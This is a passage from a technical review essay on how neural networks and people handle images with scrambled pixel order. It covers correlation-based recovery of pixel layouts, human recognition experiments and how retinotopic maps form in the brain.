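- Longformer restricts most attention to a sliding window along the sequence. It gained up to 1.8 points from other orders.
- Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates patch by patch. It did worse with every order other than rows and columns.

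These orders are all fairly regular, and a random one might lower accuracy more. Kutscher and colleagues also trained a program to search for better orders. The orders it found raised accuracy by up to 3.0 points on ImageNet and 13.4 points on a set of satellite images, so the conventional order was not the best one for these networks.

An assumption of smoothness can also make a network depend on natural pixel order. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) compared two networks that reconstruct 8×8 pieces of CIFAR photographs from a few active features. One was fully connected, and the other represented each piece as a sum of waves, leaving out the fastest ones. On natural pieces, the wave-based network reproduced 62% of the variation in pixel values and the fully connected one 59%. After a pixel permutation, the wave-based network fell to 49%, while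 the fully connected one stayed at 59%. Restoring the fast waves raised the wave-based network's score only to 53%, so leaving them out explains only part of the loss.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal models, which answer questions about images, usually have a vision encoder that turns the image into tokens and a language model that processes these tokens together with the text. In recent experiments, researchers have shuffled the image tokens before they reach the language model, which is a much milder change than scrambling the pixels.

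*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, before passing them to its language model. Accuracy fell only slightly on four sets of questions about images, and the paper concludes that such models tend to treat an image as a "bag of tokens". LLaVA-1.5 had been trained on tokens in their usual order and was not retrained on shuffled ones.

The model may still have had information about the layout despite the small loss, because the encoder had already processed the unscrambled image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that encoders can store the order of objects in the tokens, and shuffling the tokens afterwards does not remove that information. The language model also has its own, weaker way of working out the order. Pixtral, whose encoder seems to provide no information about order, did poorly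 on the paper's artificial tasks.

*Random Wins All* (2026) shuffled image tokens at every layer of the language model but kept each token's position encoding with it, and performance improved on every benchmark. In related experiments on vision networks that restrict attention to groups of tokens, random groups worked much better with position information than without it. As with the Perceiver's coordinates, the networks could handle an unusual order because each token still included its original position.

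## Recovering the pixel layout from the data

A program can work out the layout of scrambled images without labels and without seeing any image in its original order. A fixed permutation preserves the correlation between every pair of pixels, and in photographs the most strongly correlated pixels are usually neighbours. The program estimates these correlations, turns them into distances, and looks for an arrangement of the pixels that fits those distances. Cazenavette and colleagues gave their networks an easier problem, because the networks trained with the original images as targets.

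Working from pairs of pixels also avoids a search through permutations. *Unsupervised Image Descrambling and the Retina*, a 2013 blog post, proposes such a search, which keeps and recombines the candidates that put similar pixels side by side. It calculates that a 100×100 image has about 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹ permutations. The same image has only about 50 million pairs of pixels, so a computer can measure the correlation of every pair.

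### A five-pixel example

Suppose each image is a single row of five pixels, and a fixed permutation has rearranged them. A program that sees only the scrambled rows measures these correlations between positions:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **2** | | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| **3** | | | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| **4** | | | | 0.61 |

Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, convert a correlation ρ into a distance with the formula

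*D* = √(−log |ρ|)

Perfectly correlated pixels have a distance of 0, and the distance grows as the correlation weakens. The formula ignores the sign of ρ because two pixels that reliably differ, such as those on either side of an edge, are more likely to be close together than two unrelated pixels. In the example, correlations of 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37 become distances of 0.50, 0.70, 0.87 and 1.00.

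The program then links each pixel only to its closest companions. Four pairs are 0.50 apart (1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 5), and together they form a chain:

```
3 – 5 – 1 – 4 – 2
```

The program then measures distances along the links. Positions 3 and 2 are four links apart, a distance of 2.00, whereas the formula gave 1.00. The formula understates long distances, so adding up short ones is more accurate. This technique is called Isomap. Le Roux and colleagues compared it with three alternatives and found it the most robust. The alternative that used the formula's distances directly did worst.

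The last step turns distances into coordinates. For each pair of pixels, the program computes

*M*ᵢⱼ = −½ (*D*²ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + *m*)

where *r*ᵢ is the average squared distance from pixel *i* to all the pixels and *m* is the average over all pairs, counting each pixel's zero distance to itself. For positions 3 and 2, this is −½ (4 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1) = −1. When the pixels lie on a line, *M*ᵢⱼ is the product of their two coordinates, measured from the centre. The main eigenvector of *M*, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, therefore gives the coordinates themselves: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. For a two-dimensional picture, the program uses the top two eigenvectors.

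### What remains ambiguous

The reversed chain, 2 – 4 – 1 – 5 – 3, fits the correlations just as well. Distances between pixels do not distinguish left from right, so a program can recover a picture only up to rotation and reflection. A square grid has eight such versions. Ruling out any of them requires outside knowledge, such as that the sky is usually at the top.

The rotation or reflection hardly matters for a convolutional network that trains from scratch on the recovered images, because it is the same in every image and neighbouring pixels are neighbours again. It would matter more in a frozen test, where the network had learned from upright pictures.

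Pixels that hardly vary cause another ambiguity. The border of a handwritten digit image is almost always blank, so its pixels provide no useful correlations. Le Roux and colleagues left out every pixel whose standard deviation was less than 15% of the highest standard deviation of any pixel.

Layout recovery cannot work on per-image scrambles, because they give every pair of positions the same expected correlation. It might remove the extra errors that Zhang and Louis's convolutional network made under a fixed permutation, but not its near-chance error of 44–46% under per-image scrambles.

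### Accuracy on images

Le Roux and colleagues tested their program on photographs of objects against cluttered backgrounds, reduced to 27×27 pixels. They rotated, reflected and rescaled each recovered layout to match the true one as closely as possible, then measured how far the pixels were from their correct places (as a root-mean-square error):

| Number of images | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
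|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in pixels | 9.25 | 2.43 | 1.68 | 1.21 | 1.13 |

The program also worked on recordings of blues music, where the "pixels" were sound frequencies at successive moments.

These results contradict a 1992 conjecture by Yann LeCun and John Denker, who argued that the two-dimensional structure of images is a very strong assumption, perhaps too hard to learn from scratch. Le Roux and colleagues reply that there are few enough permutations for a learner to choose a good one with a realistic amount of data.

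The program itself assumes that related pixels belong close together and that the layout has two dimensions. Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, found that the second assumption may be unnecessary. They scrambled 50×50 black-and-white images of overlapping discs and placed the pixels with t-SNE, which prioritises preserving short distances. The fit improved sharply between one and two dimensions. With three or more, it depended heavily on t-SNE's settings, which suggested that two was the right number. The layout they found from these artificial images also unscrambled natural photographs scrambled with the same permutation.

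Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, rely on a different regularity, which is that images have similar statistics after a shift. Their program looks for a transformation of the scrambled pixels that behaves like a shift, and for a filter whose outputs at different places are as independent as possible. They tested it on scrambled pieces of handwritten digits and measured the correlation between the recovered and original images. They also tested the approach of Le Roux and colleagues with Isomap and with UMAP, a newer, similar method.

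| Method | 15×15 pixels | 27×27 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Efe and Ozakin | 0.995 | 0.947 |
| UMAP | 0.790 | 0.702 |
| Isomap | 0.763 | 0.611 |

Efe and Ozakin cropped the digits at random before scrambling them, which reveals some of the layout, as in the transformer experiments. Their program looks for shifts, so such crops particularly help it, and its lead might be smaller on ordinary centred digits. They acknowledge that the program may distort the images when the data only partly fit its assumptions.

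Their program also recovered digits after they scrambled the individual bits of the brightness values, with correlations of about 0.94 at both sizes. Li and Lo's attack on a cipher of this kind needed pairs of original and scrambled images. This program used only scrambled images, but they were much smaller and simpler than Li and Lo's.

### How cost and data needs grow

The number of pixel pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. A 28×28 image has about 307,000 pairs, and a 224×224 image has 1.26 billion. Efe and Ozakin's program uses matrix calculations whose number of operations grows with the cube of the number of pixels, so going from 28×28 to 224×224 would multiply the operations by about 260,000. None of the experiments in this section recovered the layout of images larger than 50×50.

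The number of images needed is harder to predict. Le Roux and colleagues estimate that the number needed to choose a good permutation of *n* pixels should be roughly proportional to *n* log *n*. The value of *n* log *n* − *n* is about 2,000 for the 400 or so pixels that vary enough to matter in handwritten digits, and about 17,000 for 2,500 pixels.

In practice, far fewer images are enough. Rahman and Nemenman needed only 157 images of 2,500 pixels each to recover distances between pixels that had a correlation above 0.9 with the true distances. With so few images, most of the correlations between pixels are unreliable, but the strong ones between close neighbours stand out, and a program can piece together the whole layout from those. Le Roux and colleagues add that small placement errors do little harm, and that each image provides evidence about every pair of pixels, much more than a single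 score for a whole permutation.

### From a recovered layout to recognition

Le Roux and colleagues turned their recovered layouts back into ordinary pictures but did not measure how well a network could classify them. An average error of about one pixel could still hurt classification, since Ivan's convolutional network lost accuracy quickly when pixels moved even short distances. The harm would depend on the kind of error, because a slightly stretched layout keeps neighbouring pixels together and one that swaps nearby pixels at random does not.

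*URLOST* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that layout recovery helps recognition. Its program computes the mutual information between every pair of pixels and sorts the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs into 64 groups that share information. These groups serve as irregular patches, and the program never places the pixels on a grid. A transformer then learns, without labels, to fill in groups that the program has hidden. To measure what the transformer had learned, Yun and colleagues used labels to train a linear classifier on its outputs.

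| Learner | Natural | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (ResNet-18) | 90.7% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, single pixels | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Transformer, recovered groups | – | 86.4% |

The last learner should do equally well on natural photographs, because it does not depend on the order of the pixels. The single-pixel transformer does not depend on it either, but is almost 30 points less accurate. A learner can therefore benefit from locality without being given the pixel layout in advance.

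The convolutional network's drop overstates the effect of its architecture. The network was trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that normally relies on crops and other altered copies of each image, and these copies may have been much less useful after scrambling.

Yun and colleagues also tested which parts of their design mattered. Accuracy fell to 55.7% with randomly chosen groups of pixels, and to 80.7% when all groups shared one matrix of input weights. Grouping related pixels therefore added about 31 points, and separate weights added about 6. Some of the 31 points probably come from the training task, because the transformer can fill in scattered hidden pixels from their visible neighbours without learning much about objects.

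In another experiment, Yun and colleagues kept every 4×4 patch in place but rearranged the pixels within each one differently. A transformer with one matrix shared by all patches reached 81.4%, and one with a separate matrix for each patch reached 87.6%. The separate matrices had learned to undo the rearrangements, so a network can recover part of the pixel layout during ordinary training.

### A simulated eye that keeps its neighbours

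In *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, Kotani and Ng (2025) simulated an eye and a model of the visual cortex that learns only from the eye's output. The model's colour vision came to have as many dimensions as the eye had receptor types, from one to four. The model also infers the positions of the receptors, but it starts with most of the layout, so this result does not show that it can unscramble an image.

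The simulated retina has 256×256 colour receptors. Kotani and Ng start with a regular grid and shift the receptors to make them denser in the centre, as in a human eye, but never move one past its neighbours. The signals reach the cortical model as an image in which neighbouring points come from neighbouring receptors, an ordering known as retinotopy.

The model learns by predicting how the signals will change when the eye makes a small movement. To predict well, it has to estimate each receptor's colour type, how strongly receptors inhibit their neighbours, and where each receptor points in the visual field. It represents the positions as a smooth, reversible warp of the image. Which receptors are next to each other is therefore built in, and the model infers how much each part of the picture is stretched or compressed.

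A random permutation would disrupt the model before it corrected the warp, because the model first uses convolutions to reverse the inhibition between neighbours and fill in missing colours. The simulation therefore provides no evidence that a brain could undo a scramble, which would also require finding the neighbours.

### Naming scrambled characters without labels

Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, trained a network to name scrambled characters without labelled images. They took text from English Wikipedia and replaced each letter with a randomly chosen handwritten image of that letter. They applied the same pixel permutation to every image. The network saw about two million of these images, in the order the letters appeared in the text.

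It also had a table of bigram frequencies, which give the probability that one letter follows another. For example, the letter after a *t* is an *h* about 14% of the time. During training, the network guesses which letter each image shows, and the program uses the table to predict the next letter from this guess. Training rewards the network when this prediction agrees with its own guess for the next image. If the network called the letters by the wrong names, its guesses would form sequences that do not look like English.

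In a second version, 26 classes of photographs from CIFAR-100 stood for the letters, with apples for *a*, aquarium fish for *b* and so on. The table gives accuracy on new images, with equal numbers from each class:

| Training | Handwritten letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram frequencies, no labels | 82.1% | 23.8% |
| Single-letter frequencies, no labels | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Same network with labels | 82.3% | 33.4% |
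| Chance | 3.8% | 3.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 23.1% for the photographs instead of 23.8%.) Single-letter frequencies were almost useless, partly because some letters, such as *l* and *h*, are about equally common. Bigram frequencies separate these two because *h* follows *t* far more often than *l* does.

The bigram table provides the names of the classes but no information about where pixels belong. The network doesn't need that information because it is fully connected, so the permutation makes no difference to it. Its success shows that knowledge of how classes follow one another can almost replace labels for handwritten letters. However, most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so Pickett and colleagues ran 64 and kept the one that best fitted the bigram frequencies.

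### Where the learner ends

A convolutional network that does badly on scrambled photographs might do well if a program first recovered the pixel layout and unscrambled the images. Whether the learner passes the test then depends on whether that program counts as part of the learner.

One reason to exclude the program is that the network itself has not changed. It still works only if neighbouring pixels are related, and a programmer who suspected a permutation has restored that relationship outside the network. But the boundary between program and network is partly an engineering choice. Yun and colleagues compute their groups before training starts, and they suggest that a future version could learn the groups and the transformer's weights together, which would make the recovery step part of the network.

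To find out which assumptions about images are built into convolution, an experimenter should test the network alone, without a recovery program. To find out whether a complete system can cope with unfamiliar inputs, the experimenter should include everything the system has available and give it the same resources on natural and scrambled images. In comparisons between people and machines, a network alone is comparable to a person who only looks at the scrambled pictures, but if the network has a recovery program, the person should have a computer too.

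Including the program still leaves some assumptions about the data. An experimenter could mix the pixel values reversibly, losing no information, so that no two of the resulting numbers were correlated. Le Roux and colleagues' method would then have no correlations to use. Efe and Ozakin's program recovered short one-dimensional signals from some reversible mixtures, with correlations of 0.96 or more, but it relies on the signals having similar statistics after a shift.

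The widest boundary includes a person or an AI agent that can write a new program when the old one fails. Hassabis's argument from universal computation concerns such a learner. Le Roux and colleagues' algorithm takes about a page of pseudocode, so a competent programmer or a current coding agent should be able to implement it. There seems to be no published demonstration from 2026 of an agent recovering a pixel layout on its own initiative, though one may exist. In a convincing demonstration, the agent would receive lists of numbers without being told that they were scrambled images. Even then, a successful agent might be recalling a method published in 2007. An experimenter could check this by using a transformation that has no published solution.

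## How well people recognise scrambled images

People recognise scrambled images well by eye, sometimes better than neural networks do, when the scrambling leaves recognisable pieces or the rough shape of the object. When every pixel moves, they do little better than chance. Almost all of this evidence comes from people with very little practice, so it shows little about what people could learn, though it does show how much disorder human vision tolerates.

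### Photographs cut into blocks

Parikh (2011), in *Recognizing Jumbled Images*, cut photographs into a square grid of blocks, shuffled the blocks at random, and had ten online workers classify each image with no time limit. The photographs showed eight kinds of outdoor scene (such as forests and streets), eight kinds of indoor scene, and six kinds of object. For outdoor scenes, accuracy dropped sharply once the grid was finer than 12×12, at which each block was about 21 pixels wide. Indoor scenes were harder, and Parikh used a 6×6 grid for them.

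Parikh found evidence that people don't recognise scrambled images by mentally reassembling them. Removing three-quarters of the blocks should make reassembly much harder, but it made no significant difference to accuracy on outdoor scenes.

A simpler explanation is that people judge each block separately and choose the most common answer. Suppose they pick the right category for a single block 30% of the time and each of seven wrong categories 10% of the time. Out of 36 blocks, the right category then gets about 11 votes and each wrong one about 4. To test this explanation, Parikh had ten workers classify every block by itself and added up their answers. The category with the most votes matched people's answer for the whole jumbled picture about as often as people agreed with each other, and it predicted their mistakes. A simple program that classified each block by colour and texture, then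 took the most common answer, was about as accurate as people on jumbled outdoor scenes and objects.

The human part of this test used only 160 images, chosen because people had answered them consistently. People may do something more elaborate with harder images.

Voting also can't explain how people recognise pictures whose parts are in a meaningful order. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A learner that only counted votes from the pieces would give both pictures the same answer, so it could never get both right. Networks that see only small patches of an image scored 1% to 6% on pairs, where guessing gives about 1%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored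 17%. The best of the 86 networks approached the human score. People therefore use the arrangement of parts when it is informative, and Parikh's results suggest that they rely on the parts themselves when it isn't.

People can recognise shuffled photographs at a glance, too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, showed 20 people photographs of objects from 16 categories, 50 per category. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, and each person saw only one version of it. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled a 3×3 grid of blocks, people kept 97% of their original accuracy. With a 6×6 grid they kept 76%. (These figures are not corrected for guessing, which matters little with 16 categories.)

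Burgert and colleagues also tested networks on the same images. Like the people, the networks had not been trained on shuffled images. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy with the 3×3 grid but only 28% with the 6×6 grid. When the same architecture was trained with a more modern procedure, which alters the training images more heavily, it kept 62% with the 6×6 grid. CLIP, a transformer trained on images paired with text, kept 76%, the same as people. Much of the human advantage over the basic network therefore came from how that network was trained. Burgert and colleagues caution that some of the alterations used in modern training resemble their shuffles, which would have given those networks a kind of practice.

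### Photographs with displaced pixels

Moving pixels in blocks keeps small pieces of a picture intact. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, also moved single pixels, which damages those pieces. They varied the block size, whether the blocks moved, and the probability that each pixel moved. The images were 320×320-pixel photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

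Malik and colleagues recruited 32 people online and kept the data from 30. Each person did 11 practice trials with feedback, then classified the same 102 test images, three for each of 34 conditions, without feedback or a time limit. The researchers also trained a separate copy of each network on each scramble, using 9,469 images, and tested it on 3,925 others.

The table gives some of the results. The retained shares allow for guessing, which would give 10%.

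| Scramble | People | Retrained ResNet-50 | Retained share, people | Retained share, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.2% | – | – |
| Each pixel moves with probability 0.5 | 100% | 83.9% | 100% | 97% |
| Each pixel moves with probability 0.8 | 64.1% | 60.7% | 60% | 66% |
| Every pixel moves | 12.8% | 47.5% | 3% | 49% |
| 80×80 blocks shuffled | 100% | 86.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 40×40 blocks shuffled | 53.4% | 86.8% | 48% | 101% |
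| 20×20 blocks shuffled | 33.0% | 85.0% | 26% | 98% |
| Pixels shuffled inside 20×20 blocks | 24.7% | 79.1% | 16% | 91% |

People had no trouble when half the pixels moved, but they were close to guessing when all of them did. A calculation shows why the collapse comes so late. Suppose a patch of 10×10 pixels is uniformly one standard deviation brighter than the picture as a whole. If each pixel moves with probability *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* of the patch stays as it was, and random pixels from the rest of the picture fill the gaps. On average, the patch is still 1 − *p* standard deviations brighter than the picture. The random pixels also add noise to the patch's average brightness, with a standard deviation of

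√(1 − (1 − *p*)²) / 10

| Probability of moving | Remaining brightness difference | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.087 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |

When 80% of the pixels have moved, a viewer can still make out a rough version of the picture by squinting or stepping back to blur it. Averaging 10×10 patches reduces a 320×320 picture to 32×32, and Parikh cites earlier work showing that people can reliably detect objects in images of that size. When every pixel has moved, blurring gives an even grey.

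Outlines seem to help people as well. In another condition, Malik and colleagues divided each picture into 16 regions that followed its edges, and shuffled all the pixels inside each region. People got 74% right, compared with 35% when the pixels were shuffled inside 16 square blocks instead. The retrained ResNet-50 did better with the blocks (66%) than with the regions (58%). Each human figure rests on only three images, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

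Under a mild scramble that moved half the pixels, people scored 16 points higher than the network, but they had already scored 14 points higher on ordinary photographs. They had also spent their lives seeing objects in fog, at a distance and behind other things, whereas the network had learned from fewer than 10,000 pictures. When each pixel moved with probability 0.8, people were still slightly more accurate, but the network kept a larger share of its original accuracy.

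The network scored 47.5% even with every pixel moved, although people see only noise in such images. Colour may explain this, because scrambling preserves an image's colours and some of the ten classes probably have typical ones. ResNet-50 averages its outputs over all positions before choosing an answer, which suits it to learning this kind of cue. People could in principle use colour too, but with 11 practice trials and no feedback afterwards, they had almost no opportunity to learn which mixture of colours went with which class.

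Malik and Mingolla (2024), in *Extreme Image Transformations Improve Latent Representations in Machines*, write that the earlier findings showed people staying accurate on globally transformed images and machines doing well on locally transformed ones. The figures support only part of this. Shuffling whole blocks is a global change, and people coped with it when the blocks were large, but with 20×20 blocks they got only 33% right, while the retrained network got 85%.

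### Doubtful figures

Three images per condition are too few to measure how accuracy depends on the scramble. When half the pixels moved within their own blocks, people scored 100% with 40×40 blocks, 47% with 80×80 blocks and 99% with 160×160 blocks. Block size would not explain the dip at 80×80, and it is more likely that this condition happened to include harder photographs.

The comparison with networks also depends on which images are used to score them. Malik and colleagues report network accuracy both on the full test set and on the three images per condition that people saw. In one condition, they divided each picture into 16 regions, shuffled the pixels within each region and moved them to another region. People scored 21%, while ResNet-50 scored 46% on the full test set but 0% on those three images. With three images, a network can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Some entries in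 the published table are "1", which probably means the network got all three right.

Two other results look like errors. VOneResNet50, a version of ResNet-50 with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, scored about 5% in most of the conditions with regions, half the score expected from guessing. The published difficulty ranking lists shuffling within regions as the second hardest of eight image types for people, although its average accuracy of 70% was the third highest.

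An earlier experiment has more serious problems. In *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, Crowder and Malik (2022) used CIFAR-100 photographs, and the only people they tested were themselves, after 17 practice images and with no time limit. They report that people did better than networks on every type of scramble except one, which rearranged the picture into long rows of separated colour values. They give the number of test trials as 93 in one place and 88 in another.

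The least believable figure is VOneResNet50's 99.66% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs. ResNet-50, which makes up most of that network, scored 47.8% in the same experiment. VOneResNet50 got only three right of the five ordinary photographs that the researchers also classified themselves. A network with 99.66% accuracy would do that badly only about once in 9,000 attempts. It also scored only 72.2% in the later experiment, which had ten classes instead of a hundred. The 99.66% might be accuracy on the training images, or a mistake in the evaluation. It should not be the baseline for measuring how much scrambling hurt the network, because it makes the drop look very large. ResNet-101's 72.1% on ordinary photographs is also suspicious, because that network scored within three points of ResNet-50 on every scramble.

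Crowder and Malik also made the task easier for people than for networks. People chose among five answers, while the networks chose among a hundred. They also enlarged the images shown to people from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels before scrambling, so each original pixel became about 16 similar ones. If scrambling moved half of these, about eight stayed near the right place.

After correcting for guessing, ResNet-50 kept more of its accuracy under the full scramble than people did. People scored 37.5% and the network 18.8%, but people chose from five answers and the network from a hundred, so guessing would give 20% and 1% respectively. People kept 22% of their above-chance accuracy, and the network kept 38%. The human score was apparently three right answers out of eight, and someone guessing would do at least that well about a fifth of the time.

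### Letters with displaced fragments

Scrambling can also happen inside the visual system, if the connections between one stage and the next are slightly out of place. Zhu, Hess and Baldwin imitated two such faults in pictures of letters (*Spatial scrambling in human vision*, 2024), and Zhu and Baldwin published a larger version of the experiment (*Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, 2026). Part of the motivation was amblyopia ("lazy eye"), which may involve misplaced connections.

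Each letter consisted of thousands of small striped patches, similar to the patterns that cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to. "Cortical" scrambling moves each patch a random distance, as if those cells' outputs went to slightly wrong places. "Subcortical" scrambling moves the smaller round spots that make up a patch, as if the cells' inputs were misplaced, and this blurs the direction of the stripes.

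Zhu and Baldwin tested 20 people, one eye at a time. A letter appeared for a quarter of a second, and the person decided whether it was *o*, *m*, *d* or *z*, then learned whether the answer was right. The researchers adjusted the amount of scrambling depending on the answers, to estimate the amount at which people would be right 62% of the time. For comparison, they trained 24 convolutional networks on each kind of scrambling and found the amount at which each network was also right 62% of the time.

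The networks did better than people in every condition. Zhu and Baldwin calculated relative efficiency by dividing the amount of scrambling people could tolerate by the amount the networks could. It averaged 13% for cortical scrambling and 9% for subcortical scrambling. The equivalent figure was 51% when the letters were covered with ordinary visual noise instead, so people's disadvantage was much larger for misplaced fragments than for added noise.

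A second comparison gave a different ranking. Zhu and Baldwin removed random patches from the networks' images until the networks did no better than people. To match human performance, the networks needed about 4% of the patches with cortical scrambling and 18% with subcortical scrambling. By this measure, people handled subcortical scrambling better than cortical scrambling.

Zhu and colleagues originally found that relative efficiency was higher for subcortical scrambling, the reverse of the 2026 result. McGill Vision Research's *Pre-print just out* reports that the original version compared eight people with networks trained separately on each kind of scrambling, and presents the result as a hint that more scrambling occurs at the earlier stage of the visual system. That inference no longer looks safe, because the 2026 version used 20 people and more networks, and its two measures disagree.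 The finding that trained networks tolerate more scrambling than people is much more secure.

This result also fits poorly with the idea that human vision is generally more robust than a convolutional network. Each network was trained on the kind of disorder it was tested on, and did worse on the other kind. The people relied on a visual system shaped mostly by ordinary letters.

### Tolerating disorder and learning a new layout

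None of these experiments gave people the retrained test with a fixed permutation. The table shows how the designs differ from it.

| Study | People | Images | Scramble | Viewing time | Practice | Networks trained on the scramble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | 10 per image | Scenes and objects | Blocks | Unlimited | None described | No, but the program ignored block positions |
| Burgert and colleagues | 20 | Objects | Blocks | 0.2 seconds | None described | No |
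| Crowder and Malik | 2 (themselves) | CIFAR-100 | Blocks and pixels | Unlimited | 17 images | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | 30 | Imagenette | Blocks, regions and pixels | Unlimited | 11 images | Yes |
| Zhu and Baldwin | 20 | Four letters | Fragments of letters | 0.25 seconds | Feedback on every trial | Yes |

Most of the scrambles are partial. Shuffling large blocks keeps nearly all neighbouring pixels together, and moving half the pixels leaves the other half in place. A person can recognise such a picture using rules learned from ordinary pictures, for example that a wheel suggests a car. After a full permutation, features such as wheels are no longer visible, so a learner needs new rules for the new layout.

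Zhu and Baldwin also drew new random displacements for each letter, so there was no fixed arrangement to learn. Their participants did at least 180 trials with feedback for each kind of scrambling, far more than in the other experiments, but could only learn to cope with misplaced fragments in general. Malik and colleagues do not say whether they reused one permutation for all the images in a condition. Reusing one would have made no practical difference to people, who saw three test images per condition and never found out the right answers.

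The networks had far more opportunity to learn than people did. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, each network went through its 9,469 training images 70 times, which gave it about 660,000 labelled presentations of a single type of scramble. The 12.8% for people was therefore measured without retraining, while the 47.5% for ResNet-50 was measured after retraining. Malik and colleagues also used photographs of bees and ants to test networks that had not trained on scrambled images, but those networks failed on the ordinary photographs too, so there was no useful comparison.

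For these reasons, neither a high human score under a partial scramble nor a score near chance under a full one is evidence of whether people could learn a permuted objective. An experiment on learning would train people on many labelled images scrambled with one permutation, then test them on new images scrambled with either that permutation or one they had never practised. If they improved equally on both, they would have become better at using colours or guessing from fragments, without learning anything about where the pixels had gone.

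## Whether a brain could learn to see through a fixed permutation

A person whose brain had received scrambled images since infancy would have had years of practice with them, unlike the participants in the experiments above. LeCun imagines such a case in the AI Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*. He treats the optic nerve as a bundle of one million fibres, each either active or inactive, and imagines a surgeon cutting it and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. LeCun is certain that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation were done in infancy. Two points close together in the world would send signals to distant parts of the cortex, and the neurons there could not combine them because they connect only locally.

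LeCun calls this a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" and uses it, together with a count of the possible yes-or-no functions of a million bits, as his evidence that human intelligence is specialised. But its premises are biological, and nobody has done the operation. The claim is also about how well the patient would see, so a patient who learned to see a little would not refute it. Ivan's convolutional network, which has the kind of local wiring LeCun has in mind, still classified 57% of scrambled photographs correctly.

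### What the optic nerve carries

The human retina processes an image before sending it through the optic nerve. It has more than 100 million light receptors but only about a million outgoing fibres, many of which signal whether a small spot of the image is brighter or darker than its surroundings. The retina makes this comparison before the signals reach the cut in the nerve, so the device would not disturb it. LeCun's scramble is therefore like scrambling the output of a network's first layer of local filters, and it would do less damage than scrambling the receptors themselves.

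Fibres from the half of each retina nearer the nose cross to the opposite side of the brain, and the others stay on their own side. Reconnecting the fibres at random would therefore send about half of all neighbouring pairs of retinal points to different hemispheres, which also makes the operation harsher than it sounds.

### How the visual map forms

Chemical signals cause retinotopy to start to form, connecting neighbouring points on the retina to neighbouring points in the visual cortex. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes this process in a visual centre of the midbrain. Fibres growing from the retina carry receptor proteins called EphAs, in amounts that vary from one side of the retina to the other. The target tissue contains a matching gradient of proteins called ephrin-As, which mostly repel the fibres. Fibres with more receptors stop earlier, so the fibres spread out in order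 of their position on the retina.

Much of this sorting in the pathway to the cortex happens before any visual input arrives. Wandell (2026), in *Visual maps and adult cortical plasticity*, cites evidence that fibres travelling between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, line up in the white matter before they enter the cortex.

Next, spontaneous activity refines the map. Waves of firing sweep across the retina before the light receptors are connected. Nearby cells fire together more often than distant ones, so the firing contains information about which cells are neighbours, as *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* explains. In mice with abnormal waves, restoring the overall amount of activity repaired the separation between the two eyes' fibres but not the map, so the map apparently depends on the pattern of firing.

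Mice without ephrin-As show what activity can do when much of the chemical guidance is missing. In these mice, fibres from distant parts of the retina can end on the same midbrain neuron, but fibres from close neighbours still end up together, according to *Different roles of axon guidance cues and patterned spontaneous activity*. The map also keeps some large-scale order. *Quantitative assessment of computational models for retinotopic map formation* reports that 10% of retinal positions projected to more than one area.

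Visual experience makes the last adjustments to the visual cortex. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that early experience could change the width of the stripes of cortex that serve each eye. Wandell puts these changes at a few tenths of a millimetre and says that in humans they seem possible only until around age eight.

### Whether scrambled neighbours could find each other

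A developing brain therefore uses correlations between points, the same kind of evidence that Le Roux and colleagues' program uses. LeCun's device would preserve those correlations, since two fibres that used to fire together would still do so.

An infant would also see enough images. An eye that moves three times a second for ten hours a day takes in about 108,000 views a day. If *n* pixels take about *n* log *n* − *n* images, in line with Le Roux and colleagues' estimate, a million fibres would need 12.8 million views, or about four months of looking. Successive views overlap, so learning would take longer, but in practice the programs needed far fewer images than estimated.

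The obstacle is the distance between the places where nerve fibres end in the brain. A program can compare any two pixels, but a brain can strengthen the connections of two fibres that fire together only if they end near each other or something links their endings. Suppose the primary visual cortex, or V1, is a flat square 4 centimetres wide in each hemisphere, which is roughly the right area. If the fibres were reconnected at random, two former neighbours that reach the same hemisphere would end about 21 millimetres apart on average.

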